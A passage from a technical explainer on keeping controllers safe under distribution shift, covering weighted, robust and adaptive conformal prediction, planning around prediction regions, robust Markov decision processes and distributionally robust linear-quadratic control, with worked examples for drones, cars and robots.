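where the brackets mean rounding up. If k is greater than N, the region must contain every possible outcome, so 90% coverage takes at least nine calibration errors.

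Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, whatever the distribution. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, but the regions are then large. However, the 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 99 errors, the coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. A stricter version guarantees at least 90% coverage for all but 5% of calibration sets. It needs at least 150 errors, and with 200 it uses the 198th smallest.

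The 90% coverage is also an average over situations. If 90% of a drone's flights are in calm air and the rest are in gusts, a region that covers 95% of outcomes in calm air and 45% in gusts still has 90% coverage overall.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the next error is no longer equally likely to take each rank. Suppose the calibration errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m, and the radius is therefore about 0.9 m. If the errors during deployment are spread evenly between 0 and 2 m, the circle contains the pedestrian only 45% of the time.

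### Reweighting or enlarging the region

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects the ranking with the density ratio. Each calibration error is weighted by the density ratio at its input. The new input is weighted the same way, and its error is treated as infinite because it is unknown and could be any size. The radius is the smallest value for which the errors up to that size carry at least 90% of the total weight.

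Suppose the 99 calibration errors come from 90 calm and nine gusty flights, and every gusty flight has a larger error than every calm one. Gusty flights make up 10% of the calibration distribution but half of the target distribution, so each gusty flight has weight 5 and each calm flight has weight 0.56. If the next flight is gusty, the total weight, including its own, is 50 + 45 + 5 = 100. The calm flights and the eight gusty flights with the smallest errors make up 90% of the total, so the radius is the 98th smallest error. Without weights, the radius would be the 90th smallest error, which covers the calm flights but hardly any gusty ones, and therefore only about half of all flights in the target distribution.

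If an input were more than about 10.6 times as likely in use as in calibration, its weight would make up more than 10% of the total, and its region would be infinite. An infinite region correctly reflects the scarcity of data there, but no planner can use it. Errors in the estimated ratio can also reduce coverage, and weighting does not correct for concept shift.

Robust conformal prediction instead enlarges the region so that it keeps the target coverage, here 90%, under every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. If the total variation distance between the calibration distribution and the one met in use is at most 0.05, a region with 95% coverage under the first has at least 90% coverage under the second, so engineers take the 95th smallest of the 99 errors. If the distance may be as large as 0.1, the region must have 100% coverage under the calibration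 distribution, and in general no amount of calibration data gives a finite region that does.

The distance can also describe how much the errors themselves grow. The worn propeller changes the force by at most 0.1 N, so adding 0.1 N to the radius preserves the coverage. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as the ordinary radius plus a correction that depends on the distance. As with an ambiguity set, the guarantee fails if the true shift exceeds the stated one.

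### Adjusting the region after each miss

A system that learns the true outcome soon after each prediction can correct its regions as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced the fixed miss rate α in the calculation of the radius with a working value α_t. After each prediction they update it by

α_{t+1} = α_t + η(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the region missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss lowers the working value by 0.045, which enlarges the next region. A hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits offset one miss.

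Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average miss rate − α = (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(ηT).

The working value cannot drift far. Once it reaches zero, the region contains everything and cannot miss, so the value rises again. Once it reaches 1, the region is empty and must miss, so the value falls. It therefore stays between −η and 1 + η, and the average miss rate differs from α by at most

[max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η]/(ηT).

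With a starting value of α₁ = 0.1, the miss rate over 1,000 steps is within 1.9 percentage points of 10%. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses.

The bound controls the average miss rate over time, not the risk at any given moment. Suppose a car spends 90% of its time on empty roads and the rest at busy crossings. If its prediction regions miss only at the crossings, but miss every time there, the miss rate is exactly 10%. The update can also make the regions smallest just as the car reaches a crossing, because sixty hits in a row on an empty road raise the working value from 0.1 to 0.4. Three misses in a row would then lower the working value only to 0.265.

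### Planning around the regions

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments Using Conformal Prediction*, combined conformal regions with model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again from the new state. Their planner predicts where other agents will be, surrounds each prediction with a region, and searches for the best path that avoids the regions. If a car must stay at least 1 m from a pedestrian and the region's radius is 0.5 m, the path must stay at least 1.5 m from the predicted position.

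Planning a safe path requires prediction regions that hold at all steps simultaneously. By the union bound, the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances at each step. Splitting a total risk of 5% equally over 20 steps therefore allows each step at most a 0.25% chance of a miss. The rule for k then requires at least 399 calibration trajectories, and with exactly 399, the radius at each step is the largest calibration error at that step.

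Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid the union bound by using the largest error along each trajectory as a single calibration error. This needs only 19 trajectories for a 5% risk, although more would give a steadier radius. However, every step gets the same radius, even though predictions usually become less accurate further ahead. Rahaman and colleagues therefore divide the error at each step by a typical error for that step before taking the largest.

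As with barrier conditions, the planner needs a fallback in case the regions leave no permissible path. When a path exists, the risk of collision is usually lower than the miss rate, because a pedestrian who steps outside the region may still be far from the car.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) uses the adaptive update in the planner so that the prediction regions can follow changes in how other agents move. With this update, the guarantee covers only the average miss rate.

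### Generating errors for the current conditions

Robust regions can be too large to plan with if a single calibration set must cover every condition. Rahaman and colleagues reduce the distribution shift that the regions must allow for by generating calibration errors for the current conditions. They assume that a quantity a vehicle can observe, such as traffic density, indicates how the distribution has changed. A diffusion model learns how the prediction errors depend on this quantity. During a drive, the vehicle measures the quantity, generates synthetic errors for that value, and calculates the region's radius from them. It then enlarges the radius to allow for the difference between synthetic and real errors.

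They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with one controlled vehicle and two moving obstacles. Across ten shifted environments, the obstacles headed for goals progressively farther to the side. They trained the diffusion model on five of these environments and held out the other five. The observable quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed.

The vehicle collided often when it used a single fixed calibration set and planned only once, at the start. Synthetic errors without the enlargement also led to some collisions. Both enlarged versions, one with a correction estimated from data and the other with one from a theoretical bound, kept the target coverage of 90% and near-perfect safety in all ten environments. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even when coverage was poor, so coverage alone was a poor predictor of how often the vehicle would crash.

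Most of the unseen conditions lay between the training conditions, which makes them easier to handle than a new kind of behaviour. Generating 500 to 1,000 errors raised the computation time to somewhat under 0.5 s per step, from 42 ms for the planner alone. That may be too slow for a vehicle that, like the simulated one, must act every 0.125 s. The method also ignores how the obstacles respond to the vehicle.

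### When a new plan changes how others move

Suppose engineers calibrate a pedestrian predictor while their car drives slowly. The prediction regions are small, so the planner chooses a faster path. Pedestrians react differently to a faster car, so the errors measured during calibration no longer represent the predictor's current errors. Recalibrating on new data would change the regions, which would change the plan and then the pedestrians' behaviour again.

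Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break this circle by changing the plan in limited steps. In each round, the car carries out the current plan many times, and the errors give a radius q that is valid for that plan. The researchers assume a limit on how far a pedestrian's path can move when the plan changes by a given amount. They also assume a limit on how much the plan changes with the radius. The product of the two limits, κ, is the greatest possible change in a pedestrian's path per unit change in radius. If the current radius is r_j, the next one must satisfy

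r ≥ q + κ|r − r_j|.

When q is smaller than r_j, the smallest solution is r = (q + κr_j)/(1 + κ). For example, if κ = 0.5 and the car starts with a radius of 2 m and measures q = 0.8 m, the next radius is 1.2 m. Shrinking the radius by 0.8 m can move the pedestrian by up to 0.4 m, which equals the margin between q and the new radius. If the new data again give q = 0.8 m, the following radius is 0.93 m.

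In a simulation, a pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, and the predictor was designed to ignore this reaction. With 1,000 trajectories per round, the radius settled near 0.78, and coverage stayed at or above the 90% target. When the region was recalibrated every round without the extra margin, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds but later recovered. With a single calibration, the radius stayed at about 0.54 and coverage fell sharply.

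A second test had one controlled drone among five others. The radius fell from 8 m to about 1 m in five rounds, and the controlled drone made better progress towards its goal. None of the compared methods caused a collision, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so the test supports the method's efficiency more than its safety. The test also used κ = 0.6, but the proof that the radius converges requires κ < 1/3.

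The weakest assumption is the limit on how strongly others react. A small change in the car's speed may lead a pedestrian to wait instead of cross, which completely changes the pedestrian's path. The method also needs a first plan that is already safe, and it needs many runs of each plan, which are easier to collect in a simulator than on a street.

### Margins for barrier functions

The same circular dependence arises when a conformal region supplies the error bound e in a barrier condition. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, took the model's largest error along each calibration trajectory and used a conformal quantile of these errors as e. But the resulting safety filter issues commands that differ from the calibration controller's, so the model's errors may differ too.

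*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which adding the margin makes a safe system unsafe. The state x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. In the model, a command u changes x at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, which has the opposite sign. The calibration controller always commands −0.3, which actually moves the state away from the boundary, so every trajectory is safe.

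The 90% quantile of the model's largest errors is about 1.34. With this margin and α = 0.5 in the barrier condition, the filter requires a command of at least 1.34 − 0.5x. It issues positive commands, which are safe under the model, but under the true dynamics every trajectory leaves the safe set within two seconds. Although a model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, it shows why a calibrated margin is valid only for the controller that produced the data.

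The remedy is the same update as for pedestrians, with e in place of the radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot in a maze with 17 round obstacles, using 200 calibration trajectories in each of 20 rounds. The margin fell from 2.75 to 2.38 and settled in about two rounds. The target was to cover the model's error in 90% of trajectories. The update covered it in 99.8%, compared with 87.2% for recalibration without the extra allowance and 66.8% for a single calibration. All three methods kept the robot safe in every run, so the update made the guarantee valid but did not reduce collisions.

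On a simulated pendulum, a single calibration was good enough. The theoretical limit on how much the errors can change grows exponentially with trajectory length, so for long tasks engineers may have to estimate it from data or accept very cautious behaviour.

### Limiting the departure from a safe policy

A system that chooses its actions at random, with known probabilities, can avoid assumptions about how strongly its surroundings react. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy π₀ and a new policy π that should perform better but may break a constraint. They mix the two by capping how much more likely the new policy can make any action:

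π_β(action) ∝ min[π(action), β · π₀(action)].

A small cap β gives the safe policy, and a large one gives the new policy.

Suppose a car's safe policy brakes late in 10% of cases and the new policy does in 80%. Late braking violates a safety limit 30% of the time, and early braking 1% of the time. The safe policy's risk is then 3.9% and the new policy's is 24.2%. With a cap of 0.5, the car brakes late in 20% of cases and the risk is 6.8%, while a cap of 2 raises late braking to 50% and the risk to 15.5%. If the permitted risk is 10%, the best cap is about 0.9, which makes the car brake late in 31% of cases.

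The engineers do not know the risk of each action, but past data from the safe policy contain both kinds of braking. They can estimate the risk for any cap by importance weighting these data with the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities. This ratio is known exactly, unlike the density ratio of inputs from an unfamiliar setting. Prinster and colleagues begin with the safest cap, raise it gradually, and stop before the estimated risk first exceeds the limit. They do this because choosing the highest cap with an acceptable estimate would favour estimates that happen to be too low. The estimate also includes one imaginary example with the worst possible loss.

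With a permitted average loss α and a largest possible loss B, they proved that the average loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one calibration example is replaced. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.118. The proof assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute over many rounds, so in practice the method uses approximations.

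In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simplified version of biomolecular design. Without the cap, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the constraints. The cap kept the share of violations near the chosen limit, and moderate limits above 60% led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. On three sets of tabular data, the method kept violations at the 20% target while choosing which examples to learn from. A related method from the same paper, which tunes a threshold instead of a policy, limited the share of false claims in answers to medical questions.

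None of these experiments involved a moving machine, and applying the results to one is not straightforward. The guarantee holds on average over situations, and only if their distribution stays the same, but a car's actions affect the situations it meets next. Most planners also choose a single command instead of drawing one at random. Two such planners may never choose the same command, in which case data from one contain no information about the other's risk.

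### Regions for a model that keeps adapting

Adaptation can invalidate an error bound calculated for the old model, as it did for the drone that refitted its drag coefficient. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) updates the bound while the model changes. The planner needs a limit on the error over its whole planning horizon, but the true error is known only after that horizon has passed. The method therefore keeps a separate threshold for each step of the horizon and updates them in turn, each after its own result is known.

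The method compares the measured state with the state the model would have predicted, so it does not require acceleration measurements. It records the largest error that accumulated over any part of the horizon. To bound the error at each moment, it assumes that this momentary error changes at no more than a known rate L. An acceleration error that peaks at D cannot vanish instantly, so it adds at least D²/(2L) to the speed error, provided the horizon is long enough. For example, if L is 4 m/s³ and the accumulated speed error is at most 0.125 m/s, the acceleration error is at most 1 m/s².

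In a simulated test, a drone had five seconds to fly through a narrow gap in changing wind while adapting every layer of a neural network. The conformal bound covered the true error 98.77% of the time, compared with a target of 90%. A bound from a conventional disturbance estimator covered it 50% of the time, and the drone using it hit an obstacle. Without adaptation, the conformal bound still covered the error 94.0% of the time, but it was too large for the drone to pass through the gap.

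The long-run guarantee contributes little to these results. At 20 steps per second, each of the ten thresholds had only about nine updates during the flight. The simulated force also included random noise, which can jump suddenly and so violates the assumed limit on the rate of change. The good coverage is encouraging, but it comes from a single scenario.

### Reacting to how serious a miss was

The adaptive update treats a near miss and a serious crash alike. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, therefore replace err_t with

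err_t · (1 + ωc_t),

where c_t is the severity of a safety violation on a scale from 0 to 1, and ω is a weight that the designer chooses. A severe violation makes the next region much larger. The long-run frequency of violations is then at most α, and their average severity, counting safe steps as zero, is at most α/ω. With α = 0.1 and ω = 5, the average severity cannot exceed 0.02.

Over a finite time T, both limits have an extra term proportional to 1/T. They require that a permissible command always exists, which Wu and colleagues expect designers to ensure with a recovery manoeuvre such as emergency braking.

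They tested the method on four simulated systems with 10,000 steps per run, and designed each task so that improving performance pushed the controller toward breaking the safety limit. The table shows results for a car that must climb a hill. It gives severity on a scale from 0 to 100, and task performance with the sign reversed so that higher performance values are better.

| Target α | Standard: violations, severity, performance | Cost-aware: violations, severity, performance |
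|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.37%, 2.08, 2.17 | 4.85%, 0.41, 2.02 |
| 0.1 | 5.98%, 0.38, 2.06 | 1.53%, 0.08, 1.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.89%, 0.02, 1.94 | 0.30%, 0.01, 1.88 |

At every target, the cost-aware method had far fewer and less severe violations, with a small loss of performance. But lowering the standard method's target also makes it more cautious, and at α = 0.01 it did better on all three measures than the cost-aware method at α = 0.1. On this task, much of the advantage may come from greater caution rather than attention to severity. The clearest benefit of the severity term was faster recovery. In another of the systems, the cost-aware controller broke the limit once after a sudden change, while the standard one broke it ten times in the same period.

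### Backup manoeuvres among moving obstacles

A planner can use a smaller prediction region if the robot can reach safety quickly. In *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation*, Hu (2026) uses a filter that allows a command only if a backup manoeuvre could then bring the drone to a safe place. The drone must avoid the obstacles' possible positions only until it gets there, a period Hu calls the exposure window.

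The length of this window matters because uncertainty about an obstacle's position grows with the square of time. Apart from sensor noise, an obstacle that accelerates at up to 1 m/s² can be 0.72 m from its predicted path after 1.2 s, and 2.4 m after 2.19 s, the full planning horizon. If calibration lowers the assumed acceleration to 0.25 m/s², the distance after 1.2 s falls to 0.18 m. Hu adjusts the assumed acceleration with an adaptive update, separately for slow and fast obstacles, because a slow obstacle may suddenly start moving.

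In a simulated crowd, a filter that assumed the worst-case acceleration prevented all 39 collisions of a learned navigation policy, but reduced the share of completed flights from 95.5% to 83.1%. The best way to recover the lost flights depended on whether the obstacles would avoid a hovering drone. If they did, the drone could brake anywhere and be safe in about 1.2 s. In that case, calibrating the assumed acceleration recovered most of the lost flights, and the choice of backup manoeuvre made little difference.

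If the obstacles did not give way, the drone had to reach a zone outside the traffic, and simple braking often left it stuck. To avoid this, it needed both the calibrated acceleration and a neural network to generate better manoeuvres, such as moving sideways into a refuge. The filter checks the safety of each manoeuvre before the drone uses it, though a poor one can still delay the drone. Hu observed no collisions with the complete system in either case, in two- or three-dimensional simulations.

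The long-run bound on the miss rate resembles the one for the adaptive update, but it weakens each time the assumed acceleration would have to exceed 1 m/s². It also covers misses anywhere in the exposure window. The drone usually replans after a single step, so a late miss often affects only a part of the plan that it never flies. Safety therefore depends more on the first moments of each plan, and on the assumption that the drone's stopping place is safe.

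## Controllers optimised for the worst-case dynamics

A planner that uses prediction regions treats their size as given and searches for a path that avoids them. Engineers can instead account for uncertainty when they choose the policy. As in distributionally robust training, they fix an ambiguity set and optimise for its worst member, but here the set contains possible disturbances or dynamics. Randomised simulation optimises average performance instead.

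Suppose action A yields a reward of 10 with an estimated probability of 0.9 and nothing otherwise, while action B always yields 8. A is worth 9 on average, so ordinary optimisation selects it. Let an adversary move up to 0.2 of the probability from one of A's outcomes to the other. In the worst case, the chance of the reward falls to 0.7 and A is worth 7, so robust optimisation selects B. It does so whenever the adversary may move more than 0.1. If the estimate of 0.9 was right, choosing B gives up an average reward of 1 per decision.

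### The robust Bellman equation

A Markov decision process (MDP) extends this choice to many steps. In state s the system takes an action a, moves to a next state s′ with some probability P(s′), and receives a reward r(s, a, s′), with later rewards discounted by γ per step. In a robust MDP, engineers know only that the probabilities for each state and action lie in a set U(s, a). The highest expected total reward that the system can guarantee from state s is its robust value v(s), which satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

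v(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ·v(s′)].

The choice between A and B is the single-step case of this equation. With more steps, the adversary also shifts probability towards states that lead to bad outcomes later. To solve the equation, a computer starts with any guess for v and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 that error falls by at least 99% in 44 passes.

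If the sets contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the resulting policy's true expected reward is at least the computed value with at least 95% confidence. Grand-Clément (2026) gives this guarantee as an exercise in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

The equation relies on an assumption called rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose the probabilities for each state and action separately. According to *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021), Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) established its role. Under rectangularity, the repeated passes converge to the robust value, and the best policy is a fixed rule with one action for each state. A weaker version separates only the states, so the probabilities for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. The best policy may then have to choose actions at random, because no single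 action is good against everything the adversary could do.

### What rectangularity costs

An adversary that makes separate choices can combine them in ways that could never occur. Suppose a drone flies out and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. On each leg, action A earns 10 with certainty when the drone flies with the wind, and with probability 0.7 when it flies against it. Action B earns 8 in either case. Taking A on both legs earns 7 + 10 = 17 on average whichever way the wind blows, compared with 16 for B. But a rectangular set also contains the case of a headwind on both legs, in which A earns only 14 on average, so the robust policy takes B.

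The excess caution grows with the number of steps. If engineers know the chance of a crash in each state only to within 0.02, a rectangular adversary can add 0.02 at every step, which cuts the chance of surviving 50 steps by almost two thirds. The caution is excessive because 50 separate estimates would rarely all err in the same direction.

Dropping the assumption removes the impossible combinations but makes the problem hard to solve. The worst wind on the way out is now the best one on the way back, so the adversary cannot choose the worst dynamics for each state separately. The Bellman equation still has a solution, but it gives the value against an adversary who can choose them separately. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a proof that the general problem is strongly NP-hard, even for convex uncertainty sets.

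Grand-Clément proves that even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard. The proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether a route through a network can visit each of its n nodes exactly once and return to the start. The reward is 1 at the start and 0 elsewhere, and the adversary chooses the transition probabilities along the network's links. The probabilities of entering each node must also sum to 1, so the adversary cannot choose the transitions from each state independently. To minimise the reward, the adversary must keep the system away from the start for as long as possible. It can reduce the total to 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if such a route exists, so computing the worst case would also solve the routing problem.

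The same task is easy with rectangular sets. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) proves that a computer can evaluate a fixed policy in polynomial time if linear inequalities define the set for each state and action. For a fixed discount factor, a computer can also find the best policy in polynomial time.

A policy that follows a fixed rule also cannot use what past transitions reveal about the dynamics. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, after which the system returns to the start and the controller chooses again. The controller does not know in advance which action is the good one, so two models are possible. The best rule that ignores the past picks at random every time and earns a discounted total of 2.37 with γ = 0.9. A policy that picks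 at random once and then sticks with the better action earns 4.29. This advantage disappears if the set of possible models also contains every mixture of the two, because the adversary can then make both actions equally good.

### Linear systems with noise of unknown distribution

For continuous states, the best-understood case is linear-quadratic control. The state x, command u and measurement y follow

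x_{t+1} = F·x_t + G·u_t + w_t and y_t = H·x_t + v_t,

where w is a disturbance and v is sensor noise. The cost adds up squared deviations and squared commands. The robust problem is to

minimise over policies the maximum over P in a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ of E_P[cost].

The Wasserstein distance here is the square root of the average squared distance moved, which keeps the worst quadratic cost finite.

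If the controller measures the full state and the noise averages zero, the best policy is the same for every noise distribution, so it doesn't need to be made robust to changes in that distribution. The distribution matters when sensors are noisy, because it affects how much weight the controller should give their readings. Suppose a drone's height error has a standard deviation of 1 m, its sensor adds noise of standard deviation σ, and the controller corrects a share K of the measured error. The mean squared error afterwards is (1 − K)² + K²σ². With σ = 1 m, this is smallest when K = 0.50.

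The worst distribution in a ball of radius 0.5 m around the sensor noise distribution has σ = 1.5 m, and the best share against it is 0.31. If σ really is 1.5 m, using this share instead of the one chosen for σ = 1 m reduces the mean squared error from 0.81 m² to 0.69 m². If σ is still 1 m, it raises the error by 15%, from 0.50 m² to 0.57 m².

*Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this pattern is general. If the ball is centred on a zero-mean Gaussian, the best policy is linear in the measurements, and the worst distribution is a Gaussian with larger variance. The result holds for Wasserstein and KL balls, sets defined by means and covariances, and several others.

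The proof compares two simpler games. In the first, the controller may use only linear policies (plus a constant), while the adversary may use any distribution with a permitted mean and covariance. This favours the adversary, so the game's value is an upper bound on the value of the original game. In the second, the adversary may use only Gaussian distributions, so the game's value is a lower bound. Linear policies are known to be best against Gaussians. The two bounds are equal, so neither restriction changes the result.

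Engineers can therefore get much of the protection by increasing the assumed noise and designing an ordinary controller for that noise. In numerical tests, Taşkesen and colleagues' exact solution greatly reduced the worst-case cost, with almost no loss of performance when the assumed distribution was correct.

Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, bounded this loss for a ball centred on observed samples. They compared the robust controller with the best linear controller designed by someone who knows the true distribution. If the ball contains that distribution, the robust controller's true cost is higher by a fraction of at most

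2ρ(2β + ρ)/λ,

where β is the largest standard deviation of the samples in any direction and λ is the smallest true variance in any direction. The form of the bound comes from the way the adversary adds noise. Raising a standard deviation from β to β + ρ raises the variance by 2βρ + ρ². The first term dominates for small radii, so the price grows at most linearly at first and at most quadratically later. With β = λ = 1, the limit is 4% for ρ = 0.01, 42% for ρ = 0.1 and 600% for ρ = 1. To keep the price below 10%, the radius can be at most about 0.025.

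### Reaching a target without leaving the safe set

A system with a low expected cost can still crash occasionally. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead maximises the probability that the system meets its specification under the worst disturbance distribution. A safety specification requires the system to stay in the safe set for T steps. A reach-avoid specification also requires it to reach a target within that time.

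The method computes a value for each state, working backwards from the last step. The value is 1 in the target and 0 outside the safe set. Everywhere else, it is the highest probability of success that any command can guarantee against every distribution in a Wasserstein ball. Duality turns the search over distributions into a finite problem. The method lets the worst-case distribution change at every step, which is overcautious if the true distribution is unknown but fixed. Chen and colleagues accept this because requiring a single distribution for all steps would make the problem intractable.

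They tested the method on a simulated heater that had to bring a room from about 23.7 to between 24.4 and 24.6 degrees within 12 steps, without leaving the range from 23 to 26. They designed the controller from a few observed disturbances. A trial counted as a success if the controller had at least a 90% true probability of meeting the specification from every starting temperature. Each row of the table gives results from 100 trials.

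| Observed disturbances | Radius, in degrees | Successful trials, robust | Successful trials, not robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 99% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 100% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 99% | 68% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 100% | 74% |
| 40 | 0.005 | 100% | 86% |

Robustness did not reduce performance here, because every successful robust policy reached the highest probability possible for this system, about 96%. Both controllers left the heater off whenever that seemed just as good, which may explain part of the gap. With one or a few observations, a non-robust controller encounters many such ties and may wrongly leave the heater off.

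Working backwards through every state is slow for larger systems, so for safety specifications Chen and colleagues also search for a certificate, a function that is at most 1 in the safe set and at most 0 outside it. In one test, the certificate was at least 0.96 at every starting state, and its expected value could fall by at most 0.0015 per step under the worst distribution. After 40 steps, the expected value was therefore at least 0.90, which is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. They built the controllers from five observations and ran each 10,000 times. The controller designed with a radius of 0.1 stayed safe in 99.3% of runs, and the one with a radius of 0.01 in 91.8%.

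### Robust reinforcement learning

Policy-gradient methods can handle problems with too many states to list in a table. They adjust a policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest. In a robust problem, changing the policy may also change the worst-case dynamics, which complicates the gradient.

Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*, compute the policy gradient backwards in time. At each step, they use duality to find where the adversary would move each possible next state. The gradient then has two parts. One resembles an ordinary policy gradient and favours actions with a high worst-case value. The other carries back the gradient of the later value, evaluated at the moved states. If the adversary has several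 equally good moves, there may be no single gradient, so the method uses a separate slope for each direction of change. For finite problems, they proved that an exact version of the method converges towards policies that no small change improves to first order, which need not be the best policies overall.

Their simplest test is a betting game. The policy sees how many heads came up in ten coin tosses, then either abstains or bets on whether the next ten will produce more or fewer. A correct bet wins 1, and a wrong bet or a tie loses 1.

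| Wasserstein radius, in heads | Numbers of heads after which the policy bets |
|---|---|
| 0 (not robust) | all except 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 2 and 8 to 10 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 9 and 10 |
| 2 | none |

After a block of fair coin flips with no heads, the next block has a 99.9% chance of containing more heads, but at a radius of 2 the policy does not bet even then. That radius is larger than the standard deviation of the number of heads, about 1.6, so the adversary can make any bet a losing one. When Hafsi and colleagues varied the coin's true bias, the policies with larger radii earned less near the assumed bias but had a better worst-case result across the whole range of biases.

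The learned policies closely matched the exact solutions in this game and in an inventory problem with 11 stock levels. The third test was a linear-quadratic problem with continuous states, which the theory's assumptions don't cover. Only a related form of that problem has a known solution. None of these problems is large, so the tests support the gradient formula more than they show that the method scales.

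Robustness need not require more training data, either. Laixi Shi of Johns Hopkins University presented proofs of this for reinforcement learning in a talk titled *Robust Decision Making Without Compromising Learning Efficiency* (MERL, 2026).

### Choosing the radius from data

The betting game supports the common objection that worst-case control is needlessly cautious, but the heater test contradicts it. The results differ mostly because of the radius. Guaranteeing that the ball contains the true distribution is usually impractical. In Martin and Belgioioso's test problem, which has over a dozen random quantities, halving a radius that gives this guarantee would take more than 10,000 times as many samples.

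Much smaller radii work well in practice. Martin and Belgioioso simulated an unstable system with two state variables for five steps, using between 50 and 50,000 samples and radii from 0.0001 to 2. With 50 or 100 samples, increasing the radius slightly from near zero lowered the true cost, because a controller optimised for so few samples fits their accidental features and a small ball prevents this. With more samples, increasing the radius only raised the cost. At large radii the cost was about the same for every sample size, so more data help only if engineers also shrink the ball.

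The heater test also used small radii. Forty observations of that disturbance typically lie at a Wasserstein distance of about 0.012 degrees from the true distribution, more than twice the radius of 0.005. The ball therefore usually did not contain the true distribution, and the formal guarantee did not apply, but all 100 trials succeeded. Chen and colleagues also point out that their theory does not explain the perfect success rate. Since small balls can work without a guarantee, engineers can reasonably try several radii on held-out data and keep the one that performs best.

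This addresses the objection of needless caution only for errors due to small samples. In both tests, the observations came from the same distribution that the controller later faced. If conditions change afterwards, a radius chosen using held-out data from the old conditions will be too small. It may be better to base the radius on differences between past seasons or sites, provided the next change is no larger.

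### Unfamiliar noise and a changed system

The linear-quadratic results also assume that engineers know the matrices F, G and H exactly. A change in the system can do much more damage than a change in the noise. Suppose the state follows x_{t+1} = x_t + b·u_t + w_t with b = 1, and the controller sets u_t = −x_t, which cancels each deviation in one step. If the noise doubles, the deviations double and grow no further. If b changes to 2.1, perhaps because the machine has dropped a heavy load, the state follows x_{t+1} = −1.1x_t + w_t. Deviations then grow by 10% per step, even if the noise is small.

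A ball around the noise distribution does not protect against this change, which acts like an extra disturbance of 1.1u. That disturbance depends on the state and therefore on earlier noise, but Taşkesen and colleagues' sets contain only noise that is uncorrelated over time. A robust MDP can include the changed system, because its sets contain transition probabilities and not just noise. But the error of 1.1u grows with the deviation from the target, so a ball with the same radius in every state is either too small far from the target or needlessly large near it.

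*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering* (Gahlawat, Khatana and colleagues, 2025) combines a robust planner with an adaptive controller to handle both kinds of uncertainty. Covariance steering plans commands that bring the mean and spread of the state to chosen values, and the planner here does this using only the known part of the dynamics. The adaptive controller, based on the L1 design that served as a baseline for Neural-Fly, counteracts the unknown forces. A theorem from earlier work guarantees that this controller keeps the distribution of the true state within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the planned one at all times. The planner can then guard against every distribution within that distance, without samples from the true system.

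For a single wall and a permitted risk of 5%, the planned average position must stay at least

2.06 · (standard deviation) + 4.47 · ρ

away from the wall. With a standard deviation of 10 cm and ρ = 5 cm, the distance is 43 cm, of which 22 cm is due to ρ. The radius includes a term for the system's ordinary noise, so better tuning cannot reduce it to zero.

The method relies on assumptions about the physics instead of samples. Engineers must know how strong the unknown forces can be and how fast they can change with the state. Those forces must also act in directions that the commands can counteract. The planner works in discrete time steps, which adds an error that the published constraints do not account for. The paper contains no experiment, so it is unclear whether ρ would be small enough for a real robot to pass between obstacles.

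## Shift caused by the system's own decisions

Robust controllers guard against outside changes, such as stronger noise or different dynamics. But a controller's own actions also determine which states it encounters, so a new policy changes the distribution of its inputs. For example, pedestrians react differently to a faster car. The same problem arises when a robot imitates an expert, a planner searches old records for better actions, developers train a language model against a learned measure of quality, or a bank or hospital acts on a forecast.

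### Imitating an expert

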